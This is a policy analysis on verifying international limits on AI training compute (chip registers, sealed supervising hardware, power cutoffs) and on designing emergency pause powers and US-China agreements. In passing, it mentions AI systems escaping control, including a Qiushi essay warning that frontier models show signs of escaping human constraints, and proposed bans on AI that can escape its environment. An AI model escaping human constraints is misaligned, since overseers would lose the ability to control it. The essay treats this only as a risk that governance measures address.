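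Operators could also prove what their chips did. They would keep a detailed record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would rerun short segments of the training in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. In principle, that data centre would report only whether the record is true, so neither side would learn the other's secrets. But both governments would have to believe that nobody had tampered with any of the data centre's chips, and Scher and Thiergart think it might take years of joint work to establish that trust.

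Matching a record shows that the declared work happened, but the site could also have run undeclared work, so the operator has to account for the rest of its capacity too. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s can perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, their operator would have to account for 99.87% of that total. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, accounting for 87% would be enough.

Ordinary records are unlikely to be accurate enough for the lower cap. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator declaring 10²⁵ FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors looking for a 0.13% discrepancy cannot tolerate an unexplained difference of 50%. At very large sites, a low cap therefore calls for continuous inspection or hardware that prevents forbidden training.

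Such hardware could be a meter in each chip that counts its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they were designed for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. A more secure proposal is to enclose the chip and a small supervising processor in a box that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could count operations, restrict connections to other chips or compare the chip's memory with the operator's declarations. If it worked, inspectors would learn little beyond whether the operator had complied.

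*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that these devices need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering is expensive or leaves traces. Even a government with a specialised laboratory would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. That difficulty is much less reassuring if a violator needs only 130 chips rather than 13,000. A flaw secretly inserted during manufacture would be worse, because it could affect a whole production run.

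### Which tools exist now

| Method | Readiness according to Scher and Thiergart | Readiness according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | High; under 1 year | Near-term | Amount and location of compute |
| Counting chips on site | High; under 1 year | Deployable now | Layout and security of the site |
| Location checks over the internet | High; 2–4 years | Near-term in software; research for tamper-resistant versions | Approximate location |
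| Sensors outside the chips | High; under 2 years, with temporary access to code | Deployable now if operators cooperate; otherwise near-term | Activity patterns, and code for a time |
| Limits on connections between chips | High; under 1 year | Near-term for outside equipment; speculative inside chips | Layout of the network |
| Repeating parts of training runs | Medium; 1–5 years | Research | Code, data and weights, if the trusted site leaks |
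| Supervising processor in a sealed box | Medium; 2–5 years | Research | Little, if secure |

The two sets of ratings measure different things. Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to design and introduce if governments were as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems within a year. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives one researcher's judgement of how far each technology has progressed in published work.

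According to both assessments, most of the methods that governments could use immediately require them to let foreigners into their data centres, while most of those that would protect their secrets are still in development. Scher and colleagues would let military and intelligence sites accept more automated checks and fewer visitors, but the checks this would require are not ready. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military sites.

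Waiting for new chips with built-in meters would take too long. The meters might need up to four years of development and another four before enough chips had them, while a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP may stop being effective within three to six years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop sealed boxes for existing chips in one or two years and install them in about another year. That might be soon enough, but no one has built a working prototype, and the installers would first have to know where the chips are.

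### Checking a pause

An emergency regime would need to verify that chips had stopped, which is simpler than verifying what they are doing. The most reliable method is to disconnect a data centre from its main and backup power. Inspectors can confirm this from the site's electricity use, and perhaps with thermal cameras, without learning anything about the computing done there. Scher and Thiergart rate this as feasible within a year. But cutting the power also stops ordinary computing in the same building, such as banking or hospital record systems, so they recommend housing AI chips separately. Governments would need to do this before an emergency.

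Some proposals, including the "Global Compute Pause Button", would make it possible to pause chips remotely. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, thousands of tiny circuits spread across each chip would check for a valid licence and stop essential functions when the licence expired. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Existing chips don't have them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the idea as requiring research.

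Refusing to renew a chip's licence also has no effect until the current one expires. If licences lasted thirty days, a pause could take thirty days to reach every chip. Under a scheme from the research organisation RAND, chips without a licence would slow to 1% of their normal performance instead of stopping. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would still have the capacity of 1,000, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. The scheme could interrupt the largest training runs but could not enforce a low compute limit.

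The political objections may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. Few governments would accept chips that the US government could switch off. Petrie and colleagues suggest that certain operations should need approval from all or most of a chosen group of governments, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

Governments can check a pause only at sites they know about, whichever method they use. If they began registering chips on the day they declared MacAskill's one-month pause and followed Scher and colleagues' timetable, they would be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10, but those between 100 and 1,000 only by day 100. A hidden cluster of 999 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP twice within the month.

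Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments start locating advanced chips before any agreement exists, by tracking resales and requiring large computing companies to report where their AI data centres are. A government can do both under its own laws, without waiting for its rivals.

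## Writing emergency powers: trigger, authority and time limit

A pause that inspectors can check still needs someone with the authority to order it. The agreement has to specify what triggers the emergency powers, who declares that the trigger has been met, what the body may order, how long its orders last and who can end them. MacAskill's convention answers some of these questions and leaves others open. Governments faced similar questions after a reactor fire, an epidemic, an oil embargo and a terrorist attack.

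### MacAskill's convention

Forethought published the proposal, *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, in January 2026. MacAskill uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Governments might then have only months or a few years to deal with AI systems that escape control, automated armies, new weapons and a rush for resources in space.

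The United States would promise in advance to stop developing frontier AI, the most advanced models, for one month once a panel of leading experts decided that this period had begun. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their frontier work and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights. MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say. He compares the plan to the founding of the United Nations, when membership was partly a reward for joining the war against the Axis. By his account, Americans wrote almost all of the Charter.

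The agenda is wide. Some treaties would limit further AI development, perhaps indirectly through energy use, and decide who may have superintelligent systems. Others would cover new weapons, solar power in space, the deuterium in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors, and any rights AI systems should have. Delegates would also discuss how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and how people would keep any economic power once machines can do their jobs.

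MacAskill considers separate conventions for these subjects but prefers a single one. He expects many of the problems to reach politicians at about the same time and to affect one another, and he wants a procedure that can also handle unforeseen problems. These are good reasons to discuss the subjects together, but weaker reasons to make a treaty on one depend on agreement about the others. If the treaties could enter into force separately, a dispute over space resources would not delay a limit on AI training.

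A more serious difficulty is that the leading country has little reason to stop. MacAskill replies that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal models, cut off supplies or attack first. He also thinks political leaders would be uneasy about a change that could cost them their positions, and that they act on ideology as well as national interest. Machine learning researchers could add pressure by agreeing to stop work if the government broke its promise. These incentives make a pause conceivable, but they would not bind a president who changed course when the pause was due.

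The treaties would have the same problem, because the United States could ignore them if it soon became far more powerful than everyone else. MacAskill suggests that negotiators build in guarantees, for example by requiring further AI development to take place in an international project. That would give other countries some control over the technology itself, which would protect them better than a signed promise.

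### What sets the powers off

MacAskill wants the threshold early enough that AI does not yet pose a serious risk of taking over and no country is so far ahead that it can ignore threats from the others. He also wants it late enough that politicians can see what is coming and AI systems can help the delegates deliberate. These conditions may never all hold at the same time. Scher and colleagues in effect predict that they won't, because they argue against waiting on the grounds that dangerous abilities may appear without warning.

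His trigger combines numbers with judgement. The panel would decide, guided by tests of AI systems, AI investment figures and economic indicators. A purely numerical trigger can go wrong, even though it looks more objective, as the experience of the International Energy Agency (IEA) shows. Oil-importing industrial countries founded the agency in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. Under their agreement, a 7% shortfall in supplies obliges members to cut consumption and share oil, and a 12% shortfall requires deeper cuts.

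In 1979 the Iranian revolution reduced oil supplies by less than 7%, yet the price of oil more than doubled. Sweden unsuccessfully asked the International Energy Agency to start sharing oil. The trigger measured a physical shortage, but much of the damage came from panic buying and higher prices. An AI trigger could fail in the same way if, say, scores on a programming test stayed below the threshold while AI sped up research in some other way.

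The International Health Regulations of 2005, the World Health Organization's (WHO) rules on outbreaks, set out two steps for identifying an emergency. First, a government that detects an unusual outbreak must consider whether its impact is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could cross borders and whether it might lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must report the outbreak to the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO then assesses whether the outbreak is an emergency.

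Two steps would suit AI as well, because even a good set of benchmarks would raise many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an intelligence explosion begins in any given quarter. Suppose also that the benchmarks detect it 90% of the time but raise an alarm in 10% of the quarters when nothing has begun. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

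With these invented but plausible numbers, two in three alarms are false. Governments can tolerate that if an alarm leads only to a panel meeting and inspections of the largest data centres, but not if every alarm stops the AI industry for a month.

A reader who commented on MacAskill's proposal also worried about false alarms, and about the alarm never being raised. The reader feared that governments might wait for a sudden explosion while the dangers of gradual progress built up, and that some might promise large concessions because they never expected to deliver them. MacAskill thinks holding the convention would do little harm if progress were slow, but this does not address the case where slow progress never triggers the convention. Drafters can easily fix that by setting a date on which the parties will meet whether or not the panel has declared anything.

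The panel would also depend on companies for its evidence, since they are the first to learn what a new model can do. Before 2005, the WHO could publish only the outbreak information that the affected country approved. In 1986, the Soviet Union did not publicly disclose the Chernobyl explosion until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. Governments then agreed that they must report such accidents. An AI agreement would similarly need to require companies to report test results and how much their own research relies on AI.

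### Who declares the emergency

MacAskill gives the decision to his expert panel but does not say who would appoint its members. If the United States chose them, China would have little reason to stop work when the panel told it to, and a panel with equal numbers from each country might deadlock.

At the WHO, the director-general decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general consults the affected government and a committee of specialists, but can make the declaration over their objections. In July 2022, most members of the committee on mpox opposed a declaration, and the director-general made one anyway. This avoids deadlock but places a lot of trust in one person.

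The experts also need public trust. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the WHO kept most members of its emergency committee anonymous to shield them from pressure. The disease proved milder than many had feared, and critics later suspected that drug companies had influenced the committee's advice. An AI panel would face stronger suspicions, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for or own shares in the companies that build them. The agreement should therefore require panel members to publish their names and interests before the first alarm.

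Under the oil agreement, the agency's staff determine whether supplies have fallen far enough to trigger emergency measures. Member governments have a few days to check the figures, and then the measures go ahead unless a special majority votes to stop or change them. Under a similar rule for AI, a finding by the panel would start the pause within, say, 48 hours unless both the United States and China voted against it. In Scher and colleagues' council, by contrast, either country can prevent action by withholding its consent.

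Reversing the vote makes inaction harder, but it also makes it harder to get governments to sign. The IEA's members were mostly allies who feared the same shortage. American and Chinese leaders would each worry about a pause coming when it would hurt their own companies more than the other country's.

### What the body may order

In crises, international bodies have sometimes taken powers that no treaty clearly gave them. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, calls these sudden expansions "authority leaps". In each, a body takes on tasks that belong to someone else, overrides the rights of those it governs, and justifies this as necessary.

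Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 without public debate. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' assets and tighten border controls. The Council had until then mostly dealt with particular conflicts, but this resolution set general laws with no end date. Many of its provisions came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only a minority of states had signed and ratified, and the resolution made them binding on every state.

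The Security Council did the same in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which orders states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Brazil, India, Pakistan and others objected that the UN Charter gave the Council no power to legislate, and that one body should not both write rules and enforce them. Their objections changed some of the wording but little else.

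In 2003, the WHO went beyond its legal authority in responding to SARS, a new lung disease that infected 8,096 people and killed 774. The organisation advised travellers to avoid ten places in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Canada. China objected fiercely and at first withheld information about its outbreaks.

| Power | What it allowed | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident conventions (1986) | No orders; states must report accidents and may ask for help | Japan reported the Fukushima accident in 2011; Russia denied causing a radioactive cloud over Europe in 2017 |
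| WHO health emergency (2005 rules) | Recommendations only | Dozens of governments restricted travel against WHO advice in early 2020 |
| IEA oil sharing (1974) | Binding cuts in consumption and sharing of supplies | Never activated it in its first fifty years, but released emergency stocks together five times from 1991 to 2022 |
| Resolution 1373 (2001) | Binding laws against terrorism in every state | All sent reports on their laws; some used the laws against domestic opponents |
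| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Binding laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups | 129 of 191 had sent a first report by April 2006, eighteen months after the deadline |

The record does not show that stronger legal powers bring better compliance. The oil agreement is binding, but its members preferred to release stocks by consensus. The WHO could only advise travellers during SARS, but its advice had great influence because people were frightened and nobody else was in charge.

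Kreuder-Sonnen argues that an international body can take emergency powers only if its most powerful members at least tacitly agree. Resolution 1373 placed almost no burden on the United States, since it largely extended American law to other countries. The travel warnings hurt China and Canada, but they protected other powerful countries from the disease. An order to stop frontier AI development would burden the United States and China most, so these precedents give little support for a body that could overrule either country. They do suggest that once the two had agreed, the Security Council could quickly require all other states to register their large clusters and to stop selling chips to countries that refused.

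A drafter also has to define what "frontier AI development" includes. If the order covers only large training runs, companies could spend the month having existing AI systems search for better methods, then use them all in the first run after the pause. This would be a serious gap, since an intelligence explosion would come from AI doing research. An order to switch off the largest data centres would close the gap and is easy to check, but it would interrupt services that people rely on. A compromise would let companies keep serving customers but limit the compute they use for their own research. Inspectors would then have to tell these uses apart, which they cannot yet do reliably without seeing an operator's code.

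*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, needs no trigger because it grants strong powers from the start. In the first phase, countries would immediately adopt laws meant to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase would create international institutions to keep the controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry, and the third would support research on powerful AI that people can control. National regulators would license models above certain sizes and enforce bans on AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environments. They could halt training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

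Under this plan, no one would have to declare an emergency, and regulators would have used their powers many times before a crisis. But governments would have to accept those powers now, while MacAskill asks them to do so only when the danger is clear.

The regulators also have to be willing to act. Under the plan they would be independent of politicians, but a critic who tested it against China's political system expects this to fail there. Chinese regulators answer to the state and the Communist Party, so they could come under pressure to overlook violations by a favoured company. Local governments also have reason to protect successful firms, which bring them growth and prestige. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected polluting industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors, until the central government sent inspectors. An AI company with connections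 in a provincial government might get similar help. It might also avoid the licensing threshold by training several smaller models and merging them later.

The critic would ask for competence and openness to outside checks instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry works roughly this way, with international inspectors alongside agencies in Party-led ministries. Party committees inside technology companies might even help enforce a treaty if the national leadership wanted it to succeed. The critic adds that the United States and its AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle than China.

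These forecasts are based on analogies with other industries, and Chinese leaders might take a threat to their own control more seriously than they take smog. But the warning matters more for a short pause. If local officials delayed inspectors by two weeks, they would use up half of a one-month pause but do little harm to a 20-year agreement.

### A one-month convention, week by week

Governments would have to finish in MacAskill's month work that usually takes a treaty conference and its preparations much longer. The two nuclear accident conventions of 1986 are the best comparison, because governments acted unusually fast and the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records the dates.

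The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April. On 21 May the agency's board decided to convene a group of experts. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts. The agency's general conference adopted them on 26 September, five months after the accident. According to IAEA records, Hungary's delegate regretted that governments had needed a major accident before they acted.

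They could work so quickly partly because they had earlier guidelines to build on. OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) explains that the IAEA had issued guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. The conventions also left out the hardest questions. States may report accidents involving nuclear weapons but don't have to, and each state that receives a request for help decides whether to give any. Rules on how to run reactors safely came later, in a separate 1994 convention. It covers only civil power plants on land and relies on states reviewing one another's reports instead of on penalties.

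A one-month AI convention that moved at the same speed might go as follows.

*Week 1.* The panel declares the emergency and the pause begins. Delegates travel, choose a chair and divide up the subjects. The organisers would struggle to decide whom to admit, because only countries that verifiably pause may take part and inspectors would so far be monitoring only the largest clusters. Most delegations would need provisional seats. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's board took more than a week to order a draft.

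In week 2, committees begin to negotiate. If inspectors reaching smaller clusters find that a country has been cheating, the convention might have to expel it. MacAskill lists ten possible subjects. The Chernobyl experts needed 26 days for two short treaties. At that rate, one team would need 130 days to write ten treaties, and five teams working at the same time would need 26. Large governments could staff five teams, but small ones probably could not and would have to accept what others wrote.

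A text by week 3 is possible, since the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 seventeen days after the September 11 attacks. But the Council has only fifteen members, it met without public debate, and the Americans arrived with a draft.

*Week 4.* If the convention matched the pace of the Chernobyl experts, the texts would be ready on day 26. Governments would then have four days to approve them, compared with the six weeks between the final drafts and their adoption in 1986. Before the pause ran out, the delegates would also have to decide whether to extend it.

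| Agreement | What negotiators started with | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 | A 1999 treaty and American laws | 17 days from the attacks |
| UN Charter | A draft the great powers had largely agreed in 1944 | 2 months of conference |
| Nuclear accident conventions | Guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | 5 months from the accident |
| Resolution 1540 | The example of Resolution 1373 | 7 months from the American proposal |
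| Oil-sharing agreement | Little | 13 months from the embargo |
| International Health Regulations | A revision that had been under way since 1995 | 2 years from the SARS alert |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Non-binding safety standards | 8 years from Chernobyl |

In the fastest agreements, either the subject was narrow or great powers had written most of the text beforehand. None covered as many unfamiliar subjects as MacAskill proposes. He expects much of the drafting to happen in advance, as it often does before a constitutional convention, and knowing that an event is coming would give research groups a reason to prepare. With texts ready to choose from, a month might be enough for one or two treaties on AI itself, but it would not be enough to settle the ownership of space.

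A signed treaty binds nobody until it enters into force. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident had two ways to shorten this delay. It took effect thirty days after only three states had consented, and it let a state declare that it would apply the convention provisionally before then. An AI convention should also allow provisional application, since otherwise companies could resume training after the pause ends and before the treaty takes effect.

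MacAskill accepts that, under his plan, the delegates would arrive too late if AI advanced from the threshold to superintelligence within days or weeks. He thinks this very unlikely and expects the change to take months or a few years. Governments could agree in advance that the pause starts as soon as the panel decides, which would at least save the delegates' travel time.

The plan also requires the United States to be more than a month ahead. If its lead were three months and a rival kept working, a one-month pause would use up a third of that lead, and two extensions would use up the rest. The first extension would therefore be harder to win than the original pause, even though a half-finished treaty would make it more necessary. MacAskill believes the lead will be long enough, but admits that the plan might fail on this point. Rivals would also have another month to steal model weights,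 though he hopes they would value a seat at the convention more.

### How long the powers last, and who can end them

One month is an unusually short limit for emergency powers. The WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months, but the director-general can renew them repeatedly. The organisation declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still extending it eleven years later. Resolution 1373 has no end date, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto its repeal.

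Kreuder-Sonnen finds that emergency powers tend to outlast their emergencies, because the states that benefit are usually the strongest members and voting rules that require broad agreement make existing powers hard to remove. Precedent also helps these powers last. After SARS, governments that had argued for years over new health regulations wrote most of the WHO's improvised powers into the 2005 text. During the euro crisis, Greece had to give the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund a veto over its economic laws to get a rescue loan, and European governments amended a treaty to make their rescue arrangements permanent. In *WHO decides on the exception?*, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe an "emergency trap", in which having such powers makes it easier and more tempting to declare the next emergency.

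But governments and courts sometimes take the powers back. In E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, which summarises his later work, Kreuder-Sonnen argues that this depends on which side wins the argument over whether the measures are proportionate. Supporters have the advantage if people still feel threatened and the measures seem to work, while opponents have it if fear has faded and the measures violate rights that nearly everyone recognises.

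After 2001 the UN Security Council took the power to make general laws against terrorism and the power to blacklist individual suspects, and its strongest members wanted to keep both. The general laws survived. They intruded mainly on the sovereignty of states, and in 2004 many people still saw terrorists with weapons of mass destruction as a grave threat. The blacklist required states to freeze the assets of suspects, who had no court to appeal to. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU measures that carried out the blacklist, because they violated fundamental rights. Fear of terrorism had receded by then, and the Council gradually gave suspects more protection.

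The WHO permanently gained the powers it had used against SARS, while the backlash over its swine flu response led to several restrictions. Both results fit the theory, since the SARS campaign stopped the disease from spreading between people within months and the swine flu response looked excessive. But the theory is less useful for prediction, because it rests on six cases and it is hard to know in advance which arguments will convince an audience.

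States would probably tolerate a permanent chip register more readily than long-term monitoring of individual researchers, who could take their governments to court. If a pause prevented a disaster, people would see only its costs, and many would conclude that the danger had never been real. They could then remember a successful AI pause as an overreaction, like the response to swine flu, rather than as a success, like the response to SARS. The panel would need to publish the evidence behind its decision, even if companies objected to revealing some of their results.

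MacAskill would let the convention extend the pause, but a drafter has to specify the vote required. If both the United States and China must agree to an extension, either can restart the race by refusing. Continuing the pause until both agree to end it would let either keep the other's industry paused indefinitely, and neither is likely to sign on those terms. A compromise would allow one automatic extension of a month if the panel found that the danger remained, and require both governments' consent for any further extension. The duties to report and to admit inspectors could continue after the pause ended, because they are much less burdensome than a pause and the panel would need them to recognise the next emergency.

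## Judging whether the political conditions exist

These voting rules matter only if the United States and China sign the agreement. Proposals often say this takes "political will", which is too vague to check, but a drafter can break it into five conditions and look for public evidence of each.

| Condition | What would show that it holds | Narrow compute treaty | Emergency regime |
|---|---|---|---|
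| Leaders in both capitals see the same danger | Both accept a cost to reduce it | Needed before signing | Needed when the trigger is met; until then, they only have to agree on the warning signs |
| Neither expects to win decisively by going on | Leaders stop treating AI as a race with a prize for the winner | Needed before signing | Needed when the pause begins |
| Each can bear the inspection | One lets the other count chips or visit a site | Needed from the first day | Chip counts needed in advance, wider access during a pause |
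| Each can bind its own companies | A law lets the government stop a training run | Needed from the first day | Needed before the trigger |
| The agreement can pass at home | Enough votes in the US Senate, or another legal form | Needed | Needed, for powers that nobody has yet used |

An emergency regime looks easier to sign because leaders can put off agreeing about the danger and about who is winning, but they still have to meet the other three conditions in advance. For example, if a government waited until the panel raised the alarm to start drafting a law to stop training runs, a one-month pause would probably end before the law passed.

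How much danger leaders have to see depends on how likely they think they are to win. Suppose a race ends either in a catastrophe, with probability q and a loss of D to each country, or in a decisive victory that gains the winner W and costs the loser the same amount. A government that gives itself a chance p of winning is better off if both sides stop when

q × D > (1 − q) × (2p − 1) × W

If p, the government's chance of winning the race, is 50%, any risk of catastrophe is enough reason to stop. If p is 70% and a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing the race, the government should prefer to stop if it puts the risk above about 4%. If p is 90%, that threshold rises to about 7%. If a catastrophe would be only twice as bad as losing, the thresholds are 17% when p is 70% and 29% when p is 90%. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores cheating, but it shows why a country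 that believes it is ahead is harder to persuade. Both countries may believe they are ahead, which would make both harder to persuade.

The formula also shows why an emergency regime is a gamble. By the time the trigger is met, leaders should have better evidence of danger, but a country whose lead has grown in the meantime will also be more confident of winning.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

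Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments agreed afterwards to hold official talks on AI. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Specialists in the Stanford DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the talks would achieve.

In June, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A Chinese report on the speech, 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), adds that he ranked this risk above safety and job losses, and that he thought China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was leading. By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China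 rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries should learn from each other's strengths in AI, prevent its misuse together and keep it under human control. During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

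The two governments used different terms for AI when they announced these results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The report on the agreed outcomes by China's state news agency, Xinhua, published in Global Times as *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), still calls it artificial intelligence. Treaty drafters would have to settle this difference, because Miotti and Wasil's draft bans superintelligence outright, and a negotiator who used that word for all AI would read the ban as covering even chatbots.

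Berkowitz also points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit overall. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

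On 10 November Bessent set out what he expected from the next meeting, in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

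Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

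### Did they agree on "minimum guardrails"?

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. If the report is accurate, this would be the year's most important step towards either kind of agreement.

Xi and Trump may well have expressed the same wish to limit AI risks, but there is no public sign that they agreed on a common rule. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on* (2026), which the Chinese government published the day they met, reports Xi saying that the two countries "should" strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI risks. It doesn't mention guardrails or an agreement on AI. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump called for cooperation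 on superintelligence but describes no specific safety mechanism. Reuters reported Trump saying that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, but he didn't say what they would be.

The next day, Bessent made a more specific claim, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting contains no such pledge, although it would fit Xi's remarks about human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. Xi and President Biden similarly affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But such pledges don't limit how powerful an AI system anyone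 may train.

A drafter can reasonably count something as agreed once both governments have published it in similar terms. By that standard, the dialogue and the incident channel count, but the guardrails and the military pledge don't yet. The channel would be useful to an emergency regime if the governments defined the incidents they must report. It adds little to a compute treaty, because a violator wouldn't report a secret training run.

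### Whether both governments fear the same thing

Chinese official language about AI has become much stronger. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, November 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay shows that Party members can now discuss the danger openly, but not that Xi would give up anything to avoid it.

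American officials also speak of shared risks, but they usually rank them below losing to China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A safety researcher at Anthropic, cited in the same article, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%. By the formula above, a president who believed that figure might prefer a mutual stop even if he were 90% sure of winning. Trump and Bessent evidently either don't believe the figure or don't think China would stop.

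American officials also seem to expect to stay ahead. After Shenzhen, Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in building its own AI chips and the technology around them. He called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they may buy under licence. A government that thinks its export controls are working has less reason to accept a cap on its own companies.

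Governments can discuss the danger at the United Nations, but the UN has little power to limit it. On 23 September, the day Xi's state visit began, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, briefed the Security Council. The General Assembly had already created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, both limited to non-military matters. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the UN generally cannot override governments on technology and that seeking consensus tends to weaken its agreements. The panel could still help an emergency regime by giving governments a common account of the evidence before an alarm.

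### Whether they could bear inspection

Wilkinson and colleagues think neither China nor the United States can accept enforceable rules at present. In their view, China cannot allow outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, has no reason to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them under its own laws.

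The objection about weights is serious, but it applies to some treaties more than others. Inspectors can count chips and check the cables between them without seeing any weights. Those methods could provide much of the verification for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a cap of 10²⁴ would probably require inspectors to read operators' code. China's position, as Wilkinson and colleagues describe it, would therefore rule out MIRI's 10²⁴ cap more clearly than a higher one.

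Nothing the American and Chinese governments announced in 2026 would let either country's officials into the other's data centres. They plan to exchange methods for testing models, which is easier because each government can choose what to share. Reports linked Nvidia's former chief executive to a suspected Chinese agent. China calls the spying accusations a smear, but the scandal has probably made American politicians even warier of Chinese inspectors.

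### Whether they could bind their own companies

On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was slowing its development too. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. These promises suggest that companies can slow down for a time, but no one can enforce them.

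*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a government with these powers could enforce most of what either design requires. The waiting period would also cover the AI research that a pause on training runs might miss.

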